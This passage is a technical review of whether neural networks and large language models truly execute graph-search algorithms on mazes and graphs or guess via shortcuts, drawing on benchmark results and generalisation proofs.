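Ren and Liu (2026) ask in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* whether HRM works towards its answers. Most of their evidence comes from Sudoku. The error on a puzzle usually stayed high for many segments and then dropped to zero in a single one, or the state settled on a wrong answer and stayed there. HRM also failed on some puzzles with only one empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time, which contradicts the assumption that it stays at a solution once it reaches one. An exact method would not fail on puzzles easier than those in HRM's training data.

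On mazes, by contrast, HRM nearly always found the solution in the first few segments or not at all. It rarely got stuck for a long time before suddenly succeeding. In most failures, its state kept changing instead of settling, which resembles the "overthinking" that Bansal and colleagues found in networks trained on 9×9 mazes.

Ren and Liu then let HRM make several attempts at each maze and took a majority vote.

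| Method | Matches the stored path (%) |
|---|---|
| HRM, one attempt | 74.5 |
| Adding an attempt with start and goal swapped | 76.7 |
| Ten versions saved during training | 92.1 |
| Both | 93.3 |

Swapping the ends does not change the length of the shortest path, and versions saved at different points in training would agree if each had learned an exact method. The gain from voting therefore shows that each version makes some mistakes of its own. It is weaker evidence of guessing, because a network with a good but approximate method would also gain from voting. Ties may also affect the figures, because a version that chose a different shortest path from the stored one would be marked wrong. Voting would favour the stored path if most versions had learned the tie-breaking rule. Swapping the ends could lead the model to a different shortest path, which may be why it helped so little.

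### Valid paths that are slightly too long

Davis and colleagues examined every maze that LDT failed to solve. They had trained six copies and tested each on 1,000 mazes, so there were 6,000 attempts and 36 failures. In three, the search ran out of time. The other 33 were wrong answers:

| Wrong answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Valid path, 2 steps too long | 22 |
| Valid path, 4 to 10 steps too long | 8 |
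| Valid path, 16 steps too long | 1 |
| Shortest path with extra cells marked | 1 |
| Does not reach the goal | 1 |

The smallest possible error in path length is two steps. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, every step changes colour, so paths between the same two cells have lengths that are all even or all odd.

LDT had thus learned almost perfectly to connect the start to the goal, and nearly all its mistakes were paths that were too long. HRM shows a similar gap between finding a valid path and finding a shortest one. About 92% of its answers were valid paths in Rodrigues and Kang's test, while the copy that Davis and colleagues trained without flipped mazes found a shortest path in 82.2% of mazes. These are different copies of the model, but the comparison suggests that about one answer in ten is a valid path that is too long.

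Checking that a path connects two cells is easier than checking that it is the shortest. Following the path from the start and checking that each cell is open and adjacent to the previous one confirms that it is valid, but doesn't show whether a shorter path exists elsewhere. Suppose two corridors leave the same junction and meet again, one after 40 steps and the other after 42. Their cells look alike, so a network must compare the total lengths to choose correctly. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues likewise put shortest paths in a harder class than connectivity for transformers.

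Breadth-first search does not need this comparison, because it reaches the meeting point through the shorter corridor first. If it starts at the goal and records each cell's distance from there, every step of a shortest path lowers that distance by exactly one, so a path's optimality can be checked cell by cell. A network that used exact distances would not return a path that is two steps too long. LDT's errors therefore suggest that it computes path length only approximately, at least in some mazes.

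The model's errors are concentrated at paths two steps longer than the shortest, but this does not show how it solves the mazes. An approximate comparison of path lengths would most often confuse paths of nearly equal length. But a maze with millions of shortest paths also has a great many that are two steps longer, so almost any small slip would probably produce one of them.

The 33 wrong answers fell on only 20 mazes, however, and four of the six copies failed on the same one. Random errors would nearly all have fallen on different mazes, so some layouts must be hard for LDT's method in particular. Training on more shortest paths per maze removed most of the errors. The three copies trained on one path per maze gave 27 wrong answers, while the three trained on up to 512 gave six. When a copy has only one path to learn from, training treats every other path of the same length as a mistake,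 which makes it harder to learn the difference between an equally short path and a longer one.

On Sudoku, by contrast, LDT gave only four wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts. Otherwise it either solved the puzzle or ran out of time. A wrong digit soon causes a conflict in some row, column or box, which the network can detect. A maze path that is two steps too long breaks no such rule, and LDT's signal for contradictions did not flag these paths.

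## Do networks shaped like graph algorithms generalise better?

The design of the small recursive models that solve Maze-Hard gives them little help in finding a search method. A graph neural network's design helps more, because its nodes already pass information along the graph's edges, as breadth-first search does. Researchers call this match between a network's structure and an algorithm's steps algorithmic alignment. If a network's update has the same form as one step of the algorithm, the network has less to learn, and the update it learns may work on graphs of any size.

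### One step of the algorithm and one layer of the network

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node when edges have weights, such as road lengths. Each node v keeps the best distance found so far, d(v). This starts at 0 for the source and at a very large number for all other nodes. In each round, every node applies the update

d(v) = min over neighbours u of [d(u) + w(u,v)]

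where w(u,v) is the weight of the edge, and v counts as its own neighbour at weight 0. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, study a network whose layers have almost the same form:

h(v) = f( min over neighbours u of g(h(u), w(u,v)), h(v) )

Here h(v) is the node's state, and f and g are small trained networks. If g adds its two inputs and f passes on the minimum unchanged, the layer is the Bellman–Ford update. The network only has to learn addition, because the layer already takes the minimum over neighbours.

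Suppose the source has an edge of weight 4 to node a and an edge of weight 1 to node b, and an edge of weight 2 joins a and b. After one round, a has distance 4 and b has distance 1. In the second round, a compares 4 with 1 + 2 and changes its distance to 3. Taking the minimum works the same way for a node with three neighbours or three thousand. A layer that adds up its messages lacks this advantage because its sums grow with the number of neighbours.

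Breadth-first search is the case where every edge has weight 1. When only reachability matters, each node can store 1 if the search has reached it and 0 if not. Each layer then replaces a node's value with the maximum of its own and its neighbours' values, so information still moves only one edge per layer.

### Training on intermediate steps

A network structured like an algorithm can still learn a different procedure. One way to discourage this is to train it on the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints. For breadth-first search, the hint after each round is the set of nodes reached so far. Petar Veličković and colleagues built the CLRS benchmark around this idea in 2022 and named it after the standard algorithms textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. It covers thirty algorithms, with training inputs of at most 16 items and test inputs of 64. For path problems, the network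 outputs a pointer from each node to the node before it on its path from the source.

Hints do not guarantee that a network follows the algorithm. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the benchmark's baseline network on a sorting algorithm and read out its answer after every step. The answer was correct for 32 of 64 lists after four steps, whereas the algorithm never finished before step 14. The network's predictions of the hint they tracked were also poor throughout, so it must have sorted the lists in some other way.

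The best current networks do well without hints. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reports an average of 96.64% on the thirty tasks, with hints used in training for ten of them. Its networks trained without hints did better on larger inputs of up to 256 items. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports 97.04% without any hints when training one network per task, and 97.20% with one network for all thirty. Choosing a design for each task raised the average to 97.98%, but Mohsenvand made some of these choices after seeing results. With the originally registered choices, the average was 94.77%.

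Both designs keep a state for every pair of nodes and update the state of (a, b) by combining those of (a, k) and (k, b) for every intermediate node k. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, has the same pattern, and so does the repeated squaring in Merrill and Sabharwal's hand-built transformer. The number of combinations grows with the cube of the number of nodes, from about 262,000 per pass for 64 nodes to about 4.1 billion for 1,600.

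### Larger graphs and different families

Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023), in *SALSA-CLRS*, argue that the original benchmark is a weak test of size generalisation because its test graphs are only four times as large as the training graphs and come from the same generator. They train networks on random graphs of up to 16 nodes and test them on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes from three families: random graphs with few edges; Watts–Strogatz graphs, which are rings of nodes with some links moved at random; and Delaunay graphs, which join points scattered on a plane to nearby points. The table gives results for PGN, often the best of their three networks, after training without hints.

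| Task and measure | Family | 16 nodes | 160 nodes | 1,600 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, % of pointers | Random | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| | Watts–Strogatz | 100.0 | 88.7 | 80.6 |
| | Delaunay | 100.0 | 90.4 | 40.3 |
| Depth-first search, % of pointers | Random | 74.2 | 29.9 | 25.8 |
| | Watts–Strogatz | 58.8 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| | Delaunay | 72.7 | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| Largest distance from a given node, % of graphs | Random | 100.0 | 100.0 | 64.6 |
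| | Watts–Strogatz | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.2 |
| | Delaunay | 100.0 | 76.9 | 0.0 |

Even the best row looks worse under exact-match scoring, which counts a graph as correct only if every pointer is right. At 98.9% accuracy, a graph with 1,600 pointers has about 18 wrong ones, and Minder and colleagues found that the networks got almost no large graphs entirely right.

Distance explains much of the difference between the graph families. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, measured how far the search has to go to reach the node furthest from the source. The distance was 2.6 to 4.1 steps on average in the benchmark's random graphs of 16 to 800 nodes, and 17 steps in Delaunay graphs of 800 nodes.

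The *GraphBench* benchmark (2025) tests seven algorithmic tasks on several kinds of graph. Outside algorithmic tasks, *Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data* (Li, Koutra and Yan, 2023) found that cycle lengths in biological graphs change with graph size and that ordinary graph networks did worse on the larger graphs.

### Reached too early, or never in the right order

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also trained 23 copies of their own network on breadth-first search, with hints. All 23 solved mazes that required 403 search steps. But on long chains of 16-node cliques, six copies marked between 22% and 92% of the nodes as reached before the search could have got to them. These six had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs.

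The cause was the node degree given to the network as an input, which breadth-first search does not need. Nearly all the training graphs had low degrees and were at most five steps deep. A high degree slowly pushed the network's internal state towards "reached", but the training searches ended before this could cause an error. Holding the degree input at a typical value repaired all six networks, and copies trained without that input were perfect on every test graph. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training set also fixed the problem.

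How a node combines messages also matters. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed the degree input but replaced averages over neighbours with sums, 15 of 23 copies failed on the chains of cliques. A node in a clique sums 15 to 18 states, while the median in training was 5. The benchmark's own networks have no degree input and take maximums, but a few copies still marked nodes too early, starting at the eighteenth step or later. So even a well-aligned network can learn an update that is right only for short searches.

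Depth-first search is hard at every size, probably because it does not suit message-passing layers. It must finish one route before starting another, whereas breadth-first search can advance from many nodes at once. Mohsenvand proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the number of repetitions needed for depth-first search must grow much faster than the logarithm of the graph's size. A version of Mohsenvand's network that ran one repetition per node and rebuilt its state from yes-or-no bits at each repetition was right on every graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes. The version that carried real numbers from one repetition to the next got 73% of pointers right at 64 nodes.

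The same difference appeared on a road map of 250 towns, where the furthest town was 63 steps from the source. All three copies of the network with yes-or-no bits found the correct previous town on the route from the source for all 250 towns, while the three copies with real numbers got 58, 27 and 137 right. The standard benchmark would not show this difference because its Bellman–Ford answers are only 4 to 7 steps deep.

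Results on other connectivity tasks are mixed. One such task is finding strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes in a directed graph that can all reach one another. On 64-node graphs, Mohsenvand's network got 90.0% of nodes right after ordinary training. Its errors came mostly from components with several entry points for edges from other components, which are rare in small training graphs. Training on more graphs with such components raised the score to 98.2%, but it fell to 87.4% on 128-node graphs.

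In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained one network on seven graph tasks. It scored 98.3% on breadth-first search, 36.4% on depth-first search and 88.2% on finding bridges. A bridge is an edge that lies on no cycle, so finding bridges is a form of cycle detection. The usual method uses depth-first search. Since the network got most depth-first pointers wrong, it probably finds bridges in some other way or relies on guesses that are usually right.

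### A guarantee for shortest paths

These experiments can test only a limited number of graphs. Nerem and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, low error on a few small graphs guarantees nearly correct shortest paths on every graph. Their simplest case is a layer with only five trained numbers, a, b, c, p and q:

h(v) = σ( c × min over neighbours u of σ(a × h(u) + b × w(u,v) + p) + q )

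The function σ replaces negative values with zero. As long as the values inside it are positive and c is too, the layer computes

min over neighbours u of [ca × h(u) + cb × w(u,v)] + cp + q

This is the Bellman–Ford update exactly when ca = 1, cb = 1 and cp + q = 0, and none of these equations depends on the size of the graph. Eight training graphs, each a path of one or two edges, are enough to force ca, cb and cp + q close to these values. If the error at every node of these graphs is below ε/20, the layer's result on any graph is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the correct one, plus or minus another ε.

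A full network has thousands of weights and many ways to fit the same small graphs. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a penalty for complexity:

loss = average error + η × number of non-zero weights

The proof works by counting weights. Suppose the network has L layers, f and g each have m layers, and the goal is K rounds of Bellman–Ford. The algorithm can be written with mL + mK + K non-zero weights. No network can fit the chosen training graphs with fewer, so a network with the lowest possible loss must have exactly this many. With so few weights, the network can compute only a simple update, and the training examples ensure that this update is Bellman–Ford.

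The guarantee requires nonnegative edge weights, a small η, and a training set that includes the particular paths and the one special graph used in the proof. The loss must also come within ε of its minimum, where ε is smaller than η, and the possible relative error grows in proportion to ε. A single run covers only K rounds, so longer paths require repeated runs. The theorem does not show that ordinary training will reach such a low loss.

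Gradient descent cannot directly reduce a count of non-zero weights, because the count changes in jumps, so in their experiments Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. They trained a network for two rounds of Bellman–Ford on a few small graphs and tested it on random graphs. The table shows the relative error in percent, by the number of nodes in the test graphs.

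| Network | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the penalty, run once | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Trained with the penalty, run three times | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Trained without it, run once | 2.02 | 2.42 | 1.83 |
| Trained without it, run three times | 6.17 | 8.81 | 9.51 |

Even the network without the penalty was about as accurate on 1,000 nodes as on 100 when run once, so the minimum in each layer probably accounts for much of the generalisation to larger graphs. The penalty matters more when the network runs repeatedly, because small errors can then build up.

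He and colleagues repeated this training and looked inside the resulting network. Ten of its 18,240 connections were enough to do the whole computation, matching the number the formula gives for two layers, two rounds, and two layers in each of f and g. Removing those ten destroyed the network's accuracy.

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extend the guarantee to other problems, including finding the total weight of a graph's minimum spanning tree. They choose a finite training set such that every possible input is close to some training example under a suitable distance measure. Their penalty limits how quickly the network's output can change as the input changes. The error on a new graph is then at most the error on the nearest training example plus the changes in the network's output and in the correct answer between the two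 graphs, all of which are small. For Bellman–Ford, a refined analysis needs far fewer training examples and uses a penalty that gradient descent can minimise, unlike the one in Nerem and colleagues' theorem. They also prove that standard message-passing networks cannot learn many other tasks.

### Exact answers within limits

Even a small error in each step could spoil a long computation. Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* that a network can learn to make no errors. Their network stores everything in bits and rounds its output back to bits after every step, which removes small errors before they build up.

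Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues train many small networks on the algorithm's instructions, written by hand, rather than on graphs. Each example pairs a pattern of bits at a single node with the bits that should replace it. After training, they average the networks' outputs and use the result as the update at every node of a graph.

The guarantees depend on the largest degree in the graph, D, and on the number of bits for each stored number, l.

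| Algorithm | Largest degree | Most nodes | Training examples, in proportion to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message flooding | D | no limit | l × D² |
| Breadth-first search | D | 2ˡ − 1 | l × D³ |
| Depth-first search | D | 2ˡ − 1 | l × D³ |
| Bellman–Ford | D | 2ˡ − 1 | l × D² |

Message flooding passes a message on until every node has it. The other three algorithms give every node its own number, so the number of bits, l, limits the size of the graph. With 10 bits, the limit is 1,023 nodes. For Bellman–Ford, the longest path without repeated nodes must also be no longer than 2ˡ − 1.

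The degree limit comes from how nodes exchange messages. A node adds up everything its neighbours send, so each neighbour must write in a separate slot. Two nodes need different slots if they are within two steps of each other. In a graph of maximum degree D, a node has at most D neighbours, each with at most D − 1 others, so at most D² nodes are within two steps of it and D² + 1 slots are enough. That is 10 slots for a maximum degree of 3 and 226 for a maximum degree of 15.

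Unlike Nerem and colleagues' theorem, this one covers the training process, but only for infinitely wide networks, and it holds with high probability rather than certainty. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues had the resources to train networks only for message flooding. On trees of seven nodes, accuracy reached 100% as they averaged more networks. They calculated that the guarantee can require thousands of networks even when D or l is below 10.

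Mohsenvand takes a third approach and checks the finished network. A version of the pair-based network works alongside a language model that reads sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker". The network decides whether one person is another's ancestor, which is reachability in a directed graph of parents and children. It trained on problems with at most 16 statements and answered every question correctly on problems with 1,000, while the language model alone fell to 44%. Because the trained network amounts to a finite table, two finite calculations can check it for every size. Mohsenvand used them to prove that all 23 networks that had learned the task are correct, provided that the family tree has no cycles and the language model reads the sentences correctly.

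### A shortcut or a legitimate reduction?

He and colleagues trained a network on shortest paths and reachability together. It was right about reachability for every node in a test set with graphs of up to 200 nodes, although its training graphs had at most six. Inside the network, however, they found no separate search for reachable nodes. The network computed the distance and then applied one more formula:

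reachability score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × s

Here s is the network's internal value for the distance. A positive score means "reachable", so the network calls a node reachable when s is below about 9.04. He and colleagues describe this as shortcut learning that is "invisible even to a large out-of-distribution test set".

The method is sound in principle because a node is reachable exactly when its distance from the source is finite. The network had to compute that distance anyway, and using the answer to one problem to solve another is a common technique called reduction. By contrast, no threshold could make the degree rule in Ye and colleagues' transformers correct, because the number of edges at two nodes does not determine whether a path joins them.

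The weak point is the threshold. Nodes that the search has not reached hold 1,000, and real distances can be anything below that, so a correct threshold must lie between the longest real distance and 1,000. The learned threshold meets this condition for all allowed distances only if s is less than about a hundredth of the distance. Otherwise the network would classify a node as unreachable if its only connection to the source were a very heavy edge, even though reachability doesn't depend on weights. Testing the same graphs with much heavier edges would show whether the reduction is complete or works only for the distances in the original tests.

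### How much the designer supplies

The strongest results depend on designers who already knew the algorithm. Nerem and colleagues chose a layer that takes minimums and picked training graphs that rule out every other solution. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves. On six tasks with weighted graphs, including the 250-town map, Mohsenvand's best network adds up route lengths by a fixed rule, not a learned one. Mohsenvand therefore treats these scores as an upper limit and reports them separately from what the network learned.

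Such a network can still be useful as a reliable component of a larger system, as with the language model and the family trees. But its success on large graphs shows only that training can fill in the missing part of a known algorithm. In Nerem and colleagues' smallest example, that part was five numbers. The recurrent maze networks had much less of a search method built in. The one that Knutson and colleagues examined most closely learned dead-end filling, which its designers had not intended.

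Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a sorting network that stores its state in discrete form, moves values only between neighbours in a chain, and receives extra training signals about one part of the algorithm's inner loop. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 or 128. When they removed only the extra signals, it failed even on lists of 16.

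## Do large language, vision and video models trace paths or guess?

The networks in the previous sections trained on graphs or mazes, whereas large commercial models learn mostly from general text, images and video and have no built-in search step in their layers. They can write out intermediate steps before answering, so researchers can sometimes read how a model reached its answer. These models change so quickly that a score means little without its date.

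### Graphs described in words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, tested OpenAI's models of the time on graph problems written in plain English. Most of their results come from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Each prompt listed the edges of a random graph and asked whether a path joined two nodes. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 94% of questions correctly for graphs of 5 to 10 nodes and 77% for graphs of 26 to 35 nodes.

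It did worse at detecting cycles, where accuracy fell from 85% on the small graphs to 53% on the large ones. Without examples it scored exactly 50% at every size, as it would if it always gave the same answer. Wang and colleagues made the graphs with cycles by adding edges to cycle-free graphs, so even counting edges should have beaten guessing.

They suspected that the model judged connectivity by how often the text mentioned each node, the written equivalent of the degree rule. To test this, they built two sets of 120 questions. Questions in the chain set name the two ends of a chain, which are connected but appear in only one edge each. Questions in the clique set name two nodes in separate dense groups, which appear in many edges but are not connected. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

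| Prompt | Ordinary graphs | Chains (always connected) | Cliques (never connected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.7 | 51.7 | 60.8 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 66.0 | 92.5 | 52.5 |
| Worked examples, answers only | 83.3 | 45.0 | 73.3 |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 85.3 | 40.8 | 85.0 |

The low scores on chains fit the suspicion, but the last row doesn't fit it well. A model that counted mentions would also fail on cliques, and this one was as accurate on cliques as on ordinary graphs. The ends of a chain are as far apart as its nodes can be, so the model may instead have failed to follow the path that far. Also, every chain answer is "yes" and every clique answer is "no", so a model that leans towards "yes" would gain on chains and lose on cliques, which is what the second row looks like. The model clearly wasn't following an exact method, but the test doesn't show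 which shortcut it used.

### Six dots and six lines

In 2025, Lotfi and colleagues tested the OpenAI models GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini on their pictures of rings and mazes. The last two reason at length before they answer. The researchers switched off tools so the models could not run code. Each figure below is the percentage of correct answers on 1,000 pictures, half of them connected, with a margin of error of about three points.

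| Picture | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ring or two, 6 nodes | 61.9 | 68.9 | 63.4 |
| One ring or two, 8 nodes | 51.6 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| One ring or two, 10 nodes | 49.9 | 50.5 | 49.8 |
| Maze, 4 by 4 | 50.6 | 55.3 | 52.4 |
| Maze, 6 by 6 | 48.4 | 49.4 | 51.2 |

The six-node pictures show the hexagon or the two triangles from the running example, drawn with crossing lines. Even on these, the best model was wrong almost a third of the time, and at ten nodes all three models did no better than guessing. Adding four solved pictures to the prompt did not help.

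These scores don't show whether the models misread the lines or read them correctly but failed to follow them. Telling which happened requires giving a model the same puzzle both as a picture and as text.

### A written search on a faulty copy

*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) makes this comparison with the MazeBench benchmark. Its main set has 100 pictures of grids from 5×5 to 13×13 with some squares blocked, and 28 of the grids have no route to the goal. The model must say whether a route exists and, if one does, give a shortest path and its length. Most of the tests ran in March 2026, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were tested in April. The table shows how many mazes each model solved at each setting for how much it reasons before answering.

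| Model | No added reasoning | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | – |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons before it answers, solved 79. Without added reasoning, the scores ranged from 2 to 15. GPT-5.4 received the same pictures at every setting, so its increase from 12 to 85 must come from the intermediate steps. Without them, GPT-5.4 mostly answered that a route existed, including for 25 of the 28 mazes that had none. At the medium setting, it made this mistake on six.

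The Claude models' written reasoning shows how they worked. On an 8×8 maze, Opus 4.6 first copied the picture into rows of text, marking each square as wall or open. It then tried a route, ran into a wall, backed up, tried others, and compared their lengths. But it had copied the maze as a 10×10 grid, so it was searching the wrong maze. Rodríguez Salgado concludes that all the models work in these two stages, first turning the picture into text and then searching it. The evidence for the GPT and Gemini models is less direct, mainly that they score higher when they use more tokens, the small units of text that models read and write.

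To test the copying stage, Rodríguez Salgado gave two Claude models the correct grid as text. Sonnet 4.6 at the low setting solved 80 mazes from text and 2 from pictures, while Opus 4.7 solved 90 from text and 31 from pictures. Both models therefore searched fairly well, and most of their failures on pictures came from miscopying the grid.

Rodríguez Salgado describes the second stage as breadth-first search carried out in prose, but the visible example is closer to trial and error. Opus 4.6 tried a few routes and chose the shortest of them, so it could have missed a shorter one, which breadth-first search would not. Rodríguez Salgado also says that people, unlike the models, can trace a 20×20 maze by eye in seconds, but did not time any people.

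Instructions did not change the models' strategy. On 20 mazes, Rodríguez Salgado told them to trace the route by eye and not to write out a grid or search step by step. Sonnet 4.6 wrote out the grid anyway. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of the 20, compared with 19 under the ordinary prompt.

Ten harder mazes of 20×20 squares show what happens when the search gets long. GPT-5.5 solved four of them, including all three that had no route. On the other six:

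- it ran out of its 8,192 tokens twice,
- it wrongly reported that there was no route once,
- and it gave the right length but a path that didn't match the answer key three times.

The token limit is tight because a 20×20 maze in this set has roughly 200 open squares, which leaves about 40 tokens per square for both the copy and the search. The three mismatched paths may not all be wrong, because the answer key lists at most 50 shortest paths per maze and an open grid can have many more.

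### The same maze in different formats

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether the way a maze is written down affects language models. The format would not affect an exact method. Each maze was written either as a list of joined cells, such as "(0,0) <--> (0,1)", or as rows of characters with "#" for walls. The mazes ranged from 5×5 to 9×9 cells and had some loops.

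When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the 5×5 mazes written as lists but only 34% of those written as characters. Across maze sizes up to 7×7, it solved 80% to 86% of the lists and 16% to 34% of the character versions. For some models, the prompt mattered as much as the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost none of the 5×5 lists when asked only for the path, but 78% when told to reason first.

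Scoring accepted only the one stored path, so a model that found an equally short route around a loop was marked wrong. This lowers the scores in both formats and probably doesn't explain the gap between them. The gap more likely arises because a list gives every edge directly, while a character grid requires the model to work out which characters are above one another, which is a separate skill from searching. *Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, June 2026) likewise found that three older models did best on small mazes given as lists of open coordinates, and far worse on pictures.

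Li and colleagues also asked the models four questions about distances in the same maze, the last identical to the first. The models worked out the answer to the repeated question again instead of reusing it. This is inefficient, but a program that ran a new breadth-first search for every question would do the same, so the repeated work is weak evidence about whether the models search correctly.

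### Many small decisions

Jiang and colleagues also measured how far a model can follow a route before making a mistake. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 on 1,050 loop-free mazes from 3×3 to 30×30 cells, asking for the whole path in one answer. All three models' success rates fell to nearly zero by the time the mazes reached 10×10 cells.

The same models could still answer single questions about much larger mazes, such as which neighbours of a cell are open or which branch of a junction leads to the goal. They were right 30% to 75% of the time, depending on the question. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models have the separate skills but cannot combine them over a long route.

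Much of the collapse might come from errors compounding across junctions, without any special difficulty in combining skills. A model that chooses the right branch 75% of the time gets through six junctions without an error in about 18% of mazes, and through ten in about 6%. The separate skills were also weak to begin with, since guessing would give 25% on most of these questions and 50% on the yes-or-no ones. Of the first errors in failed attempts, 59% were wrong branches, 39% were misread openings, and only 1% came from heading in the wrong general direction.

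In another experiment, a program walked along the corridors and asked the model only which branch to take at each junction. The program also walked back from dead ends, and the prompt listed the branches that had failed. This raised GPT-4o's success rate by up to 92 percentage points on medium-sized mazes, but the gain had mostly disappeared by 30×30. The program may account for much of the gain, because in a loop-free maze, backing out of dead ends and avoiding failed branches is most of a depth-first search and would reach the goal even with random choices, given enough attempts.

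### The strongest models of late 2026

In *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues tested newer models on pictures of mazes in September 2026. The models had to name every marked point reachable from a given point, or every coloured wall whose removal would connect two points. Half of the 300 mazes had 6×6 cells, and the other half had 12×12, 18×18 or 24×24. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for larger mazes were calculated from the published averages.

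| Model | 6×6 mazes | Larger mazes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.7 | 14.7 |

Random guessing would score 4.3% overall. GPT-6 Astra matched people on the small mazes, where the best models of 2025 were guessing, but its accuracy fell by more than half on the larger ones.

GPT-5.5 had solved 96% of MazeBench five months earlier, so its score here looks odd. The pictures are part of the reason, since the small mazes include diagonal walls and half-length walls that block nothing. Ge and colleagues also limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, whereas GPT-5.5 had used an average of 2,172 per solved maze on MazeBench at the medium setting. If the limit covers hidden reasoning, it would have cut off many searches, and the score would partly measure how briefly a model can search.

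Drawing can help a strong enough model. When Ge and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, call an image generator to picture the next state of a puzzle, its success rate on mazes rose from 22% to 62%. Two weaker models did not improve.

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested eight models on much larger graphs, given as text instead of pictures. The models had to say whether a chain of citations linked two scientific papers. Each prompt contained the reference lists of several separate groups of 100 to 250 papers each, mixed into up to 200,000 tokens of other text. All the papers were too recent to be in the models' training data.

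Tran and Saparov generated every group in the same way, so its size or number of links gave no clue to the answer. They also placed false trails, as long as the true path, at both ends of it. The questions asked for a yes or no, for the one reachable paper out of four, or for the number of reachable papers. Accuracy over all three kinds fell as the path grew longer:

| Model | Shorter paths | Paths of 32 papers |
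|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83–87% (4 to 16 papers) | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% (8 papers) | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% (4 papers) | 52% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75% (4 papers) | 41% |

On yes-or-no questions with paths of 16 papers or more, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" almost every time. On 100 yes-or-no questions of mixed length, GPT-5.6 Luna answered "no" 84 times, found only 32% of the real connections, and never reported a connection that did not exist. A model that guessed from how often the text mentions each paper would have reported some false connections too. A correct search would produce Luna's pattern if it stopped too early, like a three-layer network that carries a mark only three steps.

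Another test supports this explanation. Tran and Saparov added the option "None of these targets is reachable" to the questions with four candidates, although it was never the right answer. Luna's accuracy fell from 68% to 14%, and it wrote about half as much before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept searching and scored 97%. Luna evidently could find many of the paths, but stopped searching early when it could answer that no target was reachable.

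Raising the effort setting helped only a little. Luna improved from 38% to 48% between the low and high settings while writing eight times as much, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and the smallest Qwen model did not reliably improve. Padding the prompt to 922,000 tokens made no significant difference, so path length mattered more than prompt length. Each setting had at most 100 questions, so small differences are unreliable.

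Counting the reachable papers was hardest, because it requires visiting every paper in the group exactly once. Four of the eight models never gave a correct count. Gemini 3.8 Flash counted correctly in 79% of groups with 100 papers but 25% of groups with 250.

### What a written search or a program tests

When a model writes out a search, its procedure is often sound, but it can still fail by misreading the maze, stopping before the search is complete, or losing track of what it has visited. None of these errors is a shortcut like the degree rule, and they need different remedies. The Claude models needed a better copy of the maze, while Luna needed to continue its search.

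Running code would remove two of these problems. A model could copy the maze into a table and call a standard breadth-first search, which doesn't require the model to remember its own written steps and doesn't become less accurate on long paths. The answer would be exact for the maze as copied, so accurate copying would matter even more. If a model read each square correctly 99% of the time and its errors were random, it would copy a 13×13 grid perfectly only 18% of the time and a 20×20 grid only 2% of the time. Some errors far from the route would be harmless, but one missing wall can open a false path.

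Lotfi and colleagues and Rodríguez Salgado switched tools off because a connectivity question answered with code tests whether a model can read the input and recall a textbook program, not whether the network's layers follow edges. The 12 mazes GPT-5.4 solved without added reasoning are the better measure of that, but eight were nearly empty grids with a straight route to the goal. A written search lies between these cases. The network must perform each step itself, but it may already know the procedure from the many explanations in its training text, whereas the small transformers had to find a method from solved examples alone.

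### Which written steps carry over to larger mazes

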